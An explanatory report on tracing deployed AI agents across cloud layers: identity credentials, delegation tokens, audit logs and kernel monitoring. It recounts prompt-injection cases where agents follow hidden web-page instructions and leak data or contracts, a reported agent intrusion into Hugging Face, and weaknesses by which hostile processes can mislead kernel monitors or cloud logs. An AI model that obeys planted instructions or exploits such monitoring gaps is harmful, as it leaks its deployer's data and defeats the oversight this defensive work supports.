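# Tracing AI agents on cloud infrastructure: who launched them, what they did and where they run

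## What has to be traced, and who holds the evidence

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell (which runs typed commands), a browser or an API (which lets one program call another). Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and look for security holes. Many agents run on rented computers, and from outside they look like any other program there. Other machines can record an agent's account and network address, but these rarely show whose agent it is.

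Tracing an agent means finding out who launched it, what it did, which machine it is running on and where that machine is. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that launches it and holds the accounts it uses. One deployer may run hundreds of copies at once. Each running copy is an agent instance, with its own task, start time and permissions. To be useful, a trace has to identify the instance, because two copies of the same agent can have different tools and instructions.

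Much of the harm that needs tracing comes from honest deployers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's API, and a browsing agent that starts to leak data after it reads an instruction planted on a web page. Other deployers deliberately use agents for fraud or break-ins. Either way, the injured party sees the damage but has no direct way to contact the deployer.

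### The parts of a deployed agent

The model determines what the agent does next. It takes in text or images and returns text, which may include a request to run a command or open a page, but it cannot run the command itself. The agent runtime, also called a harness or scaffolding, is the software that calls the model, runs the requested tools and feeds back the results, repeating this until the task ends. The runtime can run on almost any machine, whereas a large model needs racks of specialised chips, so the two often sit in different buildings under different owners. In that arrangement, the model vendor is the company that hosts the model and logs each call against a customer account.

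The runtime sits on the same layers as any cloud program. A running program is a process, and the operating system gives it a number. The process often runs in a container, a walled-off set of files and permissions that shares an operating system with other containers. The container may run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Several virtual machines share one physical server, or host, in a data center. The cloud provider is the company that rents out these machines. Every layer has its own identifiers, and most of them are short-lived. A process number identifies a process only within its own operating system, a container may last seconds, and a cloud provider can give a released network address to another customer. An address in a log is therefore of little use without a time and a record of who held the address at that time.

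*Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, split such a system into separate parts. In the first version, the event log, the runtime and the sandbox (the closed workspace where the agent runs code and edits files) shared one container, so the log was lost when the container failed. The engineers then separated the three. The runtime now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting back a string of text. The log is stored outside both, so a crashed runtime can restart from the last event.

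This design helps tracing because the record remains after the machine that did the work is gone. But the log holds only what the sandbox returned, which may be much less than what happened inside it. For example, a script that the agent starts there can open a dozen network connections and return only the word "done".

### One agent in three countries

Suppose a freight company in Hamburg runs an agent to collect shipping prices. The agent's runtime is on a virtual machine in Frankfurt. It calls a model whenever it needs a decision, and the model's vendor processes the call in Sweden. The agent's tools run in a sandbox that the company rents from another provider in Brazil, so requests to carriers' websites come from a Brazilian address. The agent then gets stuck in a loop and floods the booking site of a carrier in Chile with requests.

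The agent runs in three places, and each leads to a different remedy. The carrier's logs point to a sandbox in Brazil. The model that repeatedly outputs the decision to retry is in Sweden, and the runtime that turns those decisions into requests is in Frankfurt, Germany. If the carrier blocks the Brazilian address, the runtime can open a new sandbox elsewhere. If the vendor suspends the account, the agent gets no more decisions from the model, but a script already running in Brazil may continue. To shut down the runtime, somebody has to find the machine in Frankfurt.

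Although the example is invented, customers can already buy this arrangement. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a service in which a customer can run the sandbox on its own machines or with a company such as Cloudflare or Modal, while the loop that calls the model stays with Anthropic. The model's location can also change from one call to the next. *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows an October 2025 log entry for a model call that a customer made in Zurich and AWS processed in Spain. AWS chooses the region for each call based on current capacity and performance. Depending on the setting, it chooses from seven European regions or from its commercial regions worldwide.

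According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, a model call may run in any available geography by default, but customers can restrict it to the United States by paying 1.1 times the standard rate. A separate setting controls where Anthropic stores data and runs code on its own machines. Neither setting applies to outside services. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* warns that a connected service such as Slack processes data on its own infrastructure, which may be abroad. OpenAI offers storage, but not processing, in Japan, India and several other countries. Customers rely on each provider's own account of where its machines store and process data.

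### Identification, authentication, attribution and location

"Identity" covers four tasks that need different evidence. Identification gives an agent a name, so that a system can tell it from other agents and from people. Authentication checks that the program presenting the name has a right to it. Attribution traces an action back to the agent instance, the account and the deployer behind it. Location establishes which machine the agent runs on and where that machine is.

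In the freight example, the company might name its agent "prices-17", and the carrier's site might require proof of that name before responding. When the carrier asks the next morning whose traffic brought the site down, it is asking for attribution. Succeeding at one of these jobs does not accomplish the others. An authenticated name does not show where the agent runs, and a machine's address may not show which customer is responsible, because many customers may share the machine. Even attribution to an account does not identify the person responsible if somebody stole the account or opened it under a false name.

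Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), add authorization, the decision about what an authenticated agent may do. They ask, without yet answering, whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and whether it should depend on particular hardware. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project as still soliciting comments. The project covers agents inside enterprises and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. This makes sense as a starting point, because a company wants to know its own agents and can issue them names. A stranger's agent need not present a name, and then the affected party has to rely on attribution.

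### Who can see what

The evidence for attribution is split among four parties. In the table, a "session" is a connected series of model calls that the vendor records under one account.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party (the carrier) | Requests to its own site, their times, source addresses and any accounts used there | The model vendor, the session, the deployer |
| Deployer (the freight company) | The task, the permissions, its own accounts, and the runtime's logs if it keeps them | The physical host; much of the effect on other people's systems |
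| Model vendor | The text of each call and reply, the time, the session and the customer account | What the tools did outside; the text as it stood before the runtime changed it |
| Cloud provider | The customer account, the virtual machine, its physical host and its network connections | The agent's task; the contents of encrypted traffic; machines at other providers |

Chocron and colleagues call the split between the first and third rows the observability gap. The carrier can see what the agent did but not the model calls behind it, while the vendor can see only the calls. The vendor may well have a record of the session responsible, but a complaint about traffic from Brazil gives it little to help find that session among a great many others. The same gap appeared in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which had no standard way to identify OpenAI from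 the attack traffic.

The deployer comes closest to seeing the whole chain, but it also has the most reason to withhold evidence. A malicious deployer can delete its logs or never write any. A cloud provider can link an address to a customer, but the freight example involves two providers, and the one in Brazil sees only a sandbox receiving commands from Frankfurt.

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can trace individual incidents by combining platform records, infrastructure logs, payment trails and legal process, and that tracing human attackers is difficult in the same way. They argue that these investigations can't keep up with agents acting at machine speed, because each case needs its own inquiry across several organisations. This claim is narrower and better supported than the claim that nobody can trace agents.

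Delay matters because the evidence expires. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content left out. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, customers can use the activity log for Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out models, to see who made a request, when, and from which network address. The log's standard history reaches back 90 days and omits the text of the call. AWS also offers a fuller log that includes the text, but customers have to turn it on.

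Renting a model through a cloud divides the evidence further. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* described a mode customers could choose in which nobody kept the text of calls to the model. In the default mode, AWS might keep the text, but the model's developer received nothing. A third mode let AWS share the text with the developer. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, required sharing, with retention of up to 30 days. An investigator who starts more than 30 days after a call may learn that it took place and which account made it, but not what it contained.

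The table also changes when one company fills two roles. With Managed Agents, Anthropic hosts both the model and the runtime, so it holds the log of tool calls that an ordinary vendor lacks. When a deployer runs a downloadable model on its own machines, no vendor is involved, so there is no outside record of what the model read and wrote.

### Where the demand for tracing came from

Much of this work builds on an early proposal, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom people use agents, and assesses three ways to get it. An agent identifier marks an output, such as a request to a website, as coming from an agent, and may point to a particular instance. It can carry an "agent card" that lists the underlying system, the instance's tools and goals, and the people and companies behind it. Real-time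 monitoring flags bad behaviour as it happens and requires no stored record. Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct an incident later.

The proposal relies on the company that serves the agent to users, since it already sees the agent's inputs and outputs. For agents that people run themselves, Chan and colleagues look to other parties with leverage. A bank could refuse requests that lack an identifier from a trusted source, and a cloud provider could ask large customers to prove they have such measures. Chan and colleagues do not call for immediate adoption, because the same records would let governments and companies watch the people who use agents.

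After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, AI developers, government institutes and academics from 13 countries made traceable identity one of ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, agents should have unique identifiers that others can verify, and credentials that are narrow in scope, expire and cannot be transferred. These let a counterparty check whom it is dealing with, an investigator attribute an action afterwards, and somebody step in when an agent malfunctions. The principle does not include location, although stepping in may depend on knowing where the agent is running, as the search for the Frankfurt machine shows.

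### The cryptographic tools

An identifier that anyone can copy doesn't prove which agent is using it, and Chan and colleagues expect that unique identifiers may need cryptographic backing. Five concepts matter most for tracing agents.

A hash is a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits, that a public formula computes from a file or message of any size. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Anyone who stored a log's hash on Monday can use it on Friday to check whether somebody has edited the log.

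A digital signature is evidence of who signed a message. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's software combines the private key with the message, or more often its hash, to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that someone holding the private key signed exactly this message. The message may still be false, and a thief who has the private key can produce equally valid signatures.

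The public key alone doesn't show whose it is. A certificate is a short document that links the key to a named website, company or program until a stated date, and it is signed by an authority the reader already trusts. Browsers rely on certificates whenever they open a secure web page.

An access token is a piece of data that a service accepts as permission to do certain things for a limited time. Many tokens work for whoever presents them. Booth and colleagues note that OAuth, the standard behind many such tokens, is also the main way to authorize agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting agents to tools. In Anthropic's single-container design, code that the agent wrote ran in the same container as the company's credentials, and an attacker who tricked the agent into reading them could have started new sessions. The logs would then have shown a valid token,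 even though an attacker was using it. Anthropic has since made the tokens inaccessible from the sandbox.

Attestation uses hashes, signatures and certificates to let a distant party check which machine is answering and what software it has loaded. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software it loads, and a protected chip stores the results. On request, the chip signs the hashes with a key that never leaves it, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The distant party then compares the signed hashes with those of the software it expects. The signed hashes do not show where the machine is, and they stay the same if somebody moves the server from Frankfurt to São Paulo and starts it with the same software.

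## Giving each agent its own identity at launch

An agent launched without its own identity usually uses an existing one, such as an employee's account or an API key (a fixed secret string that a service accepts as permission, and that other programs may also hold). The logs then record only the employee or the key. Launch is the best time to prevent this, because the deployer still knows the task, who asked for it and which machine will run it.

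Cloud engineers were giving ordinary programs their own identities before AI agents existed on their systems. A workload identity is a short-lived cryptographic credential that a system issues to a running program rather than to a person. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used open standard for naming programs and formatting their credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it.

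### How a program gets its credential

SPIRE has a central server, which holds the signing key, and a small helper program on every machine. The documentation calls the helper an "agent", although it has nothing to do with AI. Before anything runs, an administrator writes a registration entry on the server. The entry pairs an identifier with the conditions a program must meet to receive it, such as running under a certain user ID or from a certain file path.

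SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows the process on a virtual machine rented from AWS:

1. The helper starts and obtains a document from AWS that identifies the virtual machine. It sends the document to the server, which checks it with AWS and gives the helper a credential of its own. On other machines the proof may be a key in a security chip, or a single-use token that an administrator supplies.
2. The server sends the helper the registration entries that apply to this machine. For each entry the helper asks the server to sign a certificate, and it keeps the results ready.
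3. A program, here the agent runtime, starts and asks the helper for an identity. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties, such as its user ID, file path or container account.
4. The helper compares those properties with the entries and hands over the certificate that matches.

SPIRE's certificates last one hour by default, according to Encryption Consulting, a security firm. The helper renews each certificate before it expires, without any action by the program, and the identifier stays the same.

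Nobody has to store a password on the machine, because the evidence comes from the cloud provider and the operating system. But the proof depends on that evidence, so an intruder who controls the operating system can make the wrong process look like the right one, and the helper will give it a genuine certificate. The server limits the damage by sending each helper only the entries for its own machine.

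### What an investigator can read from an identifier

The freight company in Hamburg might give its price agent the identifier `spiffe://freight.example/ns/pricing/sa/price-agent`. The first part, "freight.example", is the trust domain, the group of programs whose identities are issued by one organisation's server. An investigator can use it to work out whose registration records to request. The organisation can choose the rest. In Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, the rest typically holds a namespace and a service account, as KubeDojo's *Module 4.8* explains. Here the namespace, "pricing", is the pricing team's area of the system, and the service account, "price-agent", is the account under which the price agent runs, so the investigator can find the team and the kind of program.

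The identifier doesn't show who started the task, which machine the agent runs on, or which country it runs in. The server's records can narrow down the machine, since they list which machines have been verified and which entries apply to each.

It also fails to separate one instance from another. If the company runs a hundred price agents under the same service account, they all meet the same conditions and receive the same name. Two copies on one machine may even receive the same certificate, because the helper hands out any stored certificate that fits. To tell instances apart, the company has to give each one its own property, such as a separate user ID, and write a new entry at every launch. The identifier could then end in "price-agent/run-17".

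A carrier in Chile could read this name but not check it without the freight company's public keys. The architecture from WIMSE, the workload identity working group at the IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, does not cover how one organisation finds another's keys. Two engineers proposed a method at the group's July 2026 meeting. For now, though, a workload identity is mostly useful inside one company or between companies that have already exchanged keys.

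### Recording on whose behalf an agent acts

Delegation is the recorded passing of authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, recommends recording it in an OAuth access token. The token's "sub" field names the user, and its "client_id" field names the agent. Other fields give the service that should accept the token, the permitted actions and the expiry time.

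Suppose Ana Keller, a manager at the freight company, asks the price agent to compare shipping rates. The agent sends her browser to the company's authorization server, the program that issues tokens. Ana logs in and approves access to the rates. The server sends the agent a code, which the agent exchanges for a token. In that exchange, the agent uses its workload credential to prove its identity. The agent never receives Ana's password, and the service that supplies the rates can log both Ana's name and the agent's.

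The price agent now starts a sub-agent to look up the Chilean carrier. OAuth's standard method for this step is Token Exchange, which the IETF published in 2020. The sub-agent sends Ana's token and its own credential to the authorization server. It gets back a new token that still names Ana as the user and lists the sub-agent as the current actor, with the price agent nested behind it. If the sub-agent starts another agent, another exchange adds a further layer.

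| What happens | User in the token | Current actor | Earlier actor | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana approves the task | Ana | price-agent | None | Read all carriers' rates for an hour |
| The sub-agent exchanges the token | Ana | chile-reader | price-agent | Read one carrier's rates for ten minutes |
| The price agent hands over its own token instead | Ana | price-agent | None | Read all carriers' rates for an hour |

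In the last row, the sub-agent makes the request but the service records the price agent, so a link is lost. Under the Token Exchange standard, a service decides on access based on the user and the current actor, and earlier actors are included only for information. An investigator needs them, but the request works without them, so nobody notices when they are missing. The standard also doesn't require the narrower permission in the second row, which depends on the company's own rules.

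Karthik Rampalli described the same problem at the IETF meeting in July. Sub-agents often use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to the receiving service to come from that parent. One participant asked how anyone could share a credential that is bound to a key. The service accepts such a credential only with a signature made by the matching private key, so a copy of the token alone doesn't work.

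Key binding works when the sub-agent is a separate program with a separate key. But many runtimes start a sub-agent by opening a second conversation with the model inside the same process. SPIRE's helper detects one process and issues one identity, so the two agents share a key even though nobody copied it. To separate them, the deployer has to run the sub-agent in its own process or have the runtime record which conversation led to each request. Two participants at the July meeting objected to treating "agent" and "workload" as the same thing, and this case supports their objection.

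Information about who sent a request can also be lost between the agent and the service. Many companies route requests through a gateway that ends one encrypted connection and opens another, so the service receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. Signing each request solves this, because the signature passes through the gateway intact. In other cases, a tool forwards the agent's token to a second service, which then records the agent as its direct caller. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the tool exchange the token for a new one. For calls within one organisation, they recommend transaction tokens, which carry a transaction's unique number and work only for that transaction.

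Calls between organisations are harder to trace. A draft that one contributor submitted to the IETF lists what a service needs to know about each action: which program is acting, what authority it holds, who delegated that authority and through how many intermediaries, and which person it ultimately acts for. The service should also be able to establish all this without contacting the agent's home organisation during the call.

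### Linking an agent to a legal person

Even a verified certificate from "freight.example" does not establish which company a court could hold responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or the agent's actions. The paper compares this to licence plates, which connect a car to its driver through a registry. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when there is a legal need, as internet providers can identify a subscriber for a criminal investigation.

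An agent may be linked to more than one party, such as the employee who used it, the manager who reviewed its work and the company that employs them both. Identity binding identifies a responsible party without relying on the deployer's own records, which is most valuable when the deployer is unwilling to share them. But somebody has to collect and protect people's identity data. Chan and colleagues accept that binding will not suit every use, partly because it could discourage whistleblowers.

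Certification adds claims about the agent itself. A certificate might list the tools that an instance can use, how it handles sensitive information or how much it may do without human approval. SPIRE cannot provide these claims because it checks only where and how a program runs. Claims about behaviour are much harder to verify, though, and can go out of date as the agent runs.

Certifiers can also fail to do their work. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. In a 2009 study, Benjamin Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Whoever issues certificates for agents would need some oversight.

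An agent ID identifies one instance and the parties behind it, much like the agent identifier in *Visibility into AI Agents*, but here it would also carry the instance's certificates. An OAuth token works for one service, so a carrier in Chile and another in Peru cannot tell from their tokens that the same instance visited both. A common ID would show this, and could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

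A SPIFFE identifier could serve as the core of an agent ID if the deployer issues one per instance. Chan and colleagues leave open how a counterparty can check that a certificate belongs to the instance it is dealing with. Giving each instance its own key would partly solve this, because the certificate could include the public key and the instance could sign with the private one. Adoption is the larger obstacle, since an ID is useless to websites that don't recognise it.

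### Shared keys, keys per type and credentials per instance

A deployer's choice of credential limits what it can prove after something goes wrong.

| Credential | What the deployer can prove later | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|
| One API key for several agents | Somebody with the key made the request | Very little at first, but replacing a leaked key disrupts every agent that uses it |
| One key for each type of agent | Somebody with, say, the price agents' key made the request; any copy could have done it | Storing and replacing a key for each type, and recording who is responsible for it |
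| A short-lived credential for each instance | Somebody with that instance's private key made the request before the credential expired | Identity servers, a helper on every machine, an entry for each launch, and records that outlast the instance |

Shared keys persist because they are often the fastest way to get a prototype working, as NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* acknowledges. The post also warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Giving each type of agent its own key narrows down which agents could have taken an action, but anyone who copies a key can still use it. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys unsuitable for authenticating agents.

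Giving each instance its own credentials provides much stronger evidence, but it makes the company dependent on the identity system. Encryption Consulting warns that when SPIRE is unavailable, programs that depend on it start failing to authenticate, and in some systems the failure spreads across a whole cluster. Running instances can keep working through a short outage on their current certificates, but a new instance that needs its own entry cannot get one until the server is back. The firm therefore recommends running spare servers and monitoring renewals.

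Giving each copy of an agent its own identity makes most sense where the copies have different tasks, users or permissions. For a hundred identical agents that read public prices, one shared credential may be enough, provided the runtime's log distinguishes between them.

Older services may accept only an API key. For these, Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the agent exchange its workload credential for one the service accepts. The exchange point can log which instance requested the exchange, but the service still receives only the second credential.

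### What is in use and what is still a draft

Companies already run SPIFFE and SPIRE, and OAuth is a finished, widely used standard. Work on adapting them to AI agents is at an earlier stage.

NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agent identity drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo's August post, draws on public comments and names SPIFFE and OAuth as starting points for companies. Its conclusions about consumers' agents are more tentative, because a business has little control over a stranger's agent and may not be able to tell it from a person, especially if the agent's user has given it a password.

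In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the agency's series of posts in October. According to the programme for Galluzzo's talk on November 10, the project to demonstrate agent identity with commercial products was still being planned. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples.

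IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven active drafts from the WIMSE group in June 2026. They cover the architecture, the identifier, the credentials and several ways for programs to authenticate to each other. API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces, counts eight versions of the architecture draft since April 2024 and notes that none of the group's documents has become an RFC, the form in which the IETF publishes its standards. In July, the editors of the credentials draft hoped to finish it before the next meeting, in San Francisco.

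The draft by Kasselman and colleagues deals directly with AI agents. It describes how to combine existing protocols and proposes no new ones. In June, Yaron Sheffer supported adopting it but told the IETF group that it felt "more like shopping list of standards" and that the relation between WIMSE and OAuth was unclear. The group adopted it, and by September 9 a group draft had replaced the original. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change. An earlier proposal on WIMSE for AI agents was on the June list only as a related document.

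Vendors are releasing products without waiting for the standards. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026) listed 16 products in November, two of them with open-source versions. One of them, Aembit, added a feature in October that gives an employee's personal agent its own identity. This identity is tied to the employee and uses short-lived credentials that the company can revoke separately.

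The large clouds also sell identities for agents. Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID in May 2025, and Amazon announced AgentCore Identity two months later. Both give each agent its own directory entry. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud also issue identities for virtual machines, which SPIRE can use as evidence in its first step, but these identify only the machine, not the agent running on it.

Governments are in a similar position to companies. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* reported a warning from the official Doug Cossa that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

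### How agent identities fail

The most common failure, and the oldest, is probably sharing an account. NIST's August post describes a common pattern in which people give their passwords to agents. Others run an agent on a laptop under their own user account. In both cases the log shows the employee's name whether the employee or the agent acted, so the employee can't prove which of them did it. Giving the agent a separate account would prevent this with little effort.

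Workload credentials are harder to misuse, but attackers can still misuse them. One SPIFFE credential format is a token that works for whoever presents it, so a thief can use a copy until it expires. Certificates tied to a private key are harder to copy, and a security chip can make the key hard to extract. But an intruder who stays on the machine may not need to extract the key if the chip will sign on request. An attacker who takes over the identity server can issue a valid credential in any agent's name.

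Some agents keep running after their work is no longer needed. Suppose Ana leaves the company while her price agent is halfway through a long task. SPIRE continues to renew the agent's certificate as long as the machine and the program still match the entry, whether or not anyone still wants the work done. Her delegation token may also remain valid for a while. A service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time won't detect that the company has closed her account. It can check with the authorization server whether the token is still active, but that requires an extra call.

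The draft by Kasselman and colleagues lets services subscribe to security notices so that they learn quickly when a session is revoked. A service that receives such a notice must stop using cached tokens that are no longer valid. The deployer can also delete the registration entry when the task ends. The helper can then no longer renew the certificate, so an hour-long certificate expires within an hour.

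Some agents, however, are supposed to keep working while their user is away. At the July meeting, Paul Carlton presented a way for a program to reach a user's data when it cannot contact the user, and attendees discussed whether WIMSE or the OAuth group should handle it. Until a standard exists, the deployer has to decide how long an approval lasts and record it at launch.

A hijacked agent is a harder case because its identity is still correct. Suppose a carrier's web page contains hidden instructions to send out the company's shipping contracts, and the price agent follows them. Its user ID and file path are unchanged, so the helper keeps renewing its certificate. The token correctly names Ana and the price agent. Every field in the log is accurate, even though Ana never asked the agent to send the contracts.

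Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to credentials, which stops the web page from extracting the agent's key through the model. The key can still be misused, because the runtime will use it whenever the model requests a tool. Narrow permissions help more against misuse. A token that only allows the agent to read carriers' rates can't be used to open the contracts.

The company could also have Ana approve each sensitive action. NIST warns in its post that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. If Ana did the same, her approval would prove little about what she wanted. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for a clear distinction between what a person intended and what an agent did. To make that distinction in Ana's case, an investigator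 would need a record of the web page the agent read before it acted, which neither the certificate nor the token contains.

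## Linking a process to its agent and to the machine it runs on

Investigations often start with an unexpected process, such as a script that reads a password or connects to an unfamiliar address. An engineer then has to work out which agent started the process, who deployed that agent, and which physical machine the process ran on. The operating system, the container software, the cloud provider and the deployer each hold only part of this information, so the engineer links their records using identifiers that appear in more than one of them.

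### From a process to its deployer

Every Linux process has a parent, the process that started it. If a monitor logs the parent each time a process starts, an engineer can trace a suspicious process back to the agent runtime. Process numbers are too ambiguous for this, because Linux reuses them and a process in a container can have one number there and another on the machine. Tetragon, an open-source monitor for Kubernetes systems, gives every process a longer identifier. In the sample records in Tetragon's *Process execution*, this identifier encodes the machine's name, a clock reading and the process number. The records also include the parent's identifier, the container, and the pod, which is Kubernetes' term for one or more containers that start and stop together.

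The next step is to link the pod to the cloud account. Programs on AWS usually act through a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited time. Each time a program takes on a role, AWS issues a temporary access key, and the period in which the program uses that key is called a role session. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, normally records the key's ID with every request. *EKS Role Unchaining* (2024), a guide from the security company Mitiga, explains how to trace a request back to the pod by taking the key's ID from the request's log entry and searching for the earlier entry in which AWS issued that key.

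The detail in the earlier entry depends on how the pod got its credentials. EKS, AWS's Kubernetes service, offers two methods. The older one records the namespace and service account, and the engineer has to work out which cluster (group of machines) they belong to. With the newer one, Pod Identity, AWS attaches the names of the cluster, namespace, service account and pod, and the pod's UID, an identifier that Kubernetes does not reuse.

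Suppose the freight company runs its price agent on EKS in Frankfurt and lets the agent run commands in its own container instead of the sandbox in Brazil. Early on November 12, a monitor flags a Python process for connecting to an unknown address. The audit log shows that somebody read a database password two seconds earlier. The engineer assembles the following chain (all times in UTC).

| Link | Record | What the engineer finds |
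|---|---|---|
| Process | Kernel trace | 02:14:06.31: Python starts as process 4131. 02:14:09.02: it connects to the unknown address |
| Parent process | Kernel trace | 02:14:06.24: a shell starts as process 4127, and later starts Python |
| Agent runtime | Kernel trace and runtime log | The shell's parent is the runtime. 02:14:06.12: the runtime receives a model reply asking for this command |
| Container | Kernel trace and Kubernetes records | The container has run since 01:58:41, in a pod whose UID ends in 9c1e |
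| Virtual machine | Kubernetes records and cloud inventory | The pod is on "worker-3", a virtual machine in the Frankfurt region |
| Cloud role | Cloud audit log | 01:58:44: AWS issues a key to pod 9c1e. 02:14:07: a request with that key reads the password |
| Agent instance | Deployer's launch record | 01:58:39: the launcher creates pod 9c1e for price-agent/run-17, at Ana Keller's request |
| Deployer | Cloud account records | The account belongs to the freight company |

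The pod's UID appears in the Kubernetes records, the audit log and the launch record, and matching them by UID is more reliable than matching them by timestamp.

The evidence about the password is weaker than the evidence about the connection. The access key belongs to the pod, so any program in the pod could have used it at 02:14:07. To tie the request to process 4131, the engineer needs a trace entry that shows this process contacting AWS's password store at that moment. The launch record identifies run-17 only because the company gave that run its own pod. If ten runs shared a pod, the engineer would need the runtime's log to tell them apart.

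A cloud provider can see the virtual machine and the customer account, but usually not the processes inside the machine. It can give the customer the machine's ID and the time of the suspicious traffic, and the customer then has to trace the traffic to a process and its agent.

### Weak points in the cloud log

According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the log may omit the access key's ID for security reasons. In that case the role session's name can help, because the log includes it in another field. In an example from Datadog Security Labs, EKS built the session name from the names of the cluster and the pod.

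The chain also becomes harder to follow when a program uses one role to take on another. AWS offers a field for this called source identity, which holds the original user's identity and stays in the log through every later role. An administrator has to configure it, and AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* warns that AWS does not control the value. If the runtime writes "Ana Keller" there for every task, the log will show her name even when someone else launched the task.

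A program can also use the machine's credentials. Each virtual machine on AWS can get its own credentials from a local metadata service, and according to AWS, a pod that shares the machine's network can always reach this service. AWS's standard tools use the pod's credentials when Pod Identity is on, but a hostile script could request the machine's credentials instead. The audit log would then show the machine's role. One field shows that the credentials came from the metadata service, but it doesn't identify the pod.

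### How the kernel records an agent's actions

The kernel trace in the example comes from the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, a program has to use a system call, which is a request to the kernel. eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) lets an administrator attach small programs to chosen points in the Linux kernel, and each one runs every time the kernel reaches its point. Before loading one of these programs, the kernel checks that it will finish and use memory safely.

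When an agent starts a shell, an attached program can copy the process number, the user, the command and the container's identifier into a buffer. A separate program reads the buffer and writes the log. Other attached programs do the same for file access and network connections. This requires no changes to the agent and no support from its runtime.

Where a monitor attaches to the kernel affects how far an investigator can trust its log. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, point out that a system call recorded on arrival may never take effect, because the kernel can still refuse it. The recorded file name may also be wrong. Many system calls only point to a name in the program's memory, and a hostile program can change the name after the monitor reads it but before the kernel does. In Linux 6.14, 282 of the 407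 system calls take at least one pointer into the program's memory, and 96 of those take a pointer to a file name or file handle.

Attaching a monitor at the kernel's security checks is safer, because by then the kernel has made its own copy of the name. The monitor can also record only the operations the kernel allowed, and it can attach to a single container so that it never runs for the others. In a test that started 50,000 short processes, Houssel and colleagues found that attaching to a single container added 0.45% to processor time, compared with 1.66% when the monitor recorded everything and filtered the log afterwards.

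### Matching system events to the model's tool calls

A kernel trace shows that a shell started, but it doesn't show that a model asked for it. The model's reply is encrypted when it passes through the kernel. AgentSight, an open-source monitor that Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe, gets around this by also attaching to the encryption library that the runtime uses. There it reads outgoing text before encryption and incoming text after decryption. It then looks for three signs that a system event came from a particular reply:

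1. The process descends from the agent runtime.
2. The event follows the reply closely, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. A file name, web address or command from the reply also appears in the system call.

In the freight example, the shell meets all three conditions because it descends from the runtime, it starts 120 milliseconds after the reply, and its command matches. The connection to the unknown address comes 2.9 seconds after the reply, well outside the window. Only ancestry links that connection to the agent, unless the address also appeared in the reply.

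After matching, AgentSight gives the combined trace to a second language model, which looks for actions that do not fit the agent's task.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows down Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by running each of three tasks three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight increased the running time by 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%.

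The AgentSight paper also reports trying the tool on three problems. In the first, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions linked to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. In the second problem, AgentSight caught a research agent repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. In the third, the trace showed six coding agents on one project delaying each other by locking files.

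These cases show that the combined trace is useful, but not how accurate it is. Zheng and colleagues say the three signs together establish cause definitively, but they did not count how often AgentSight linked an event to the wrong reply.

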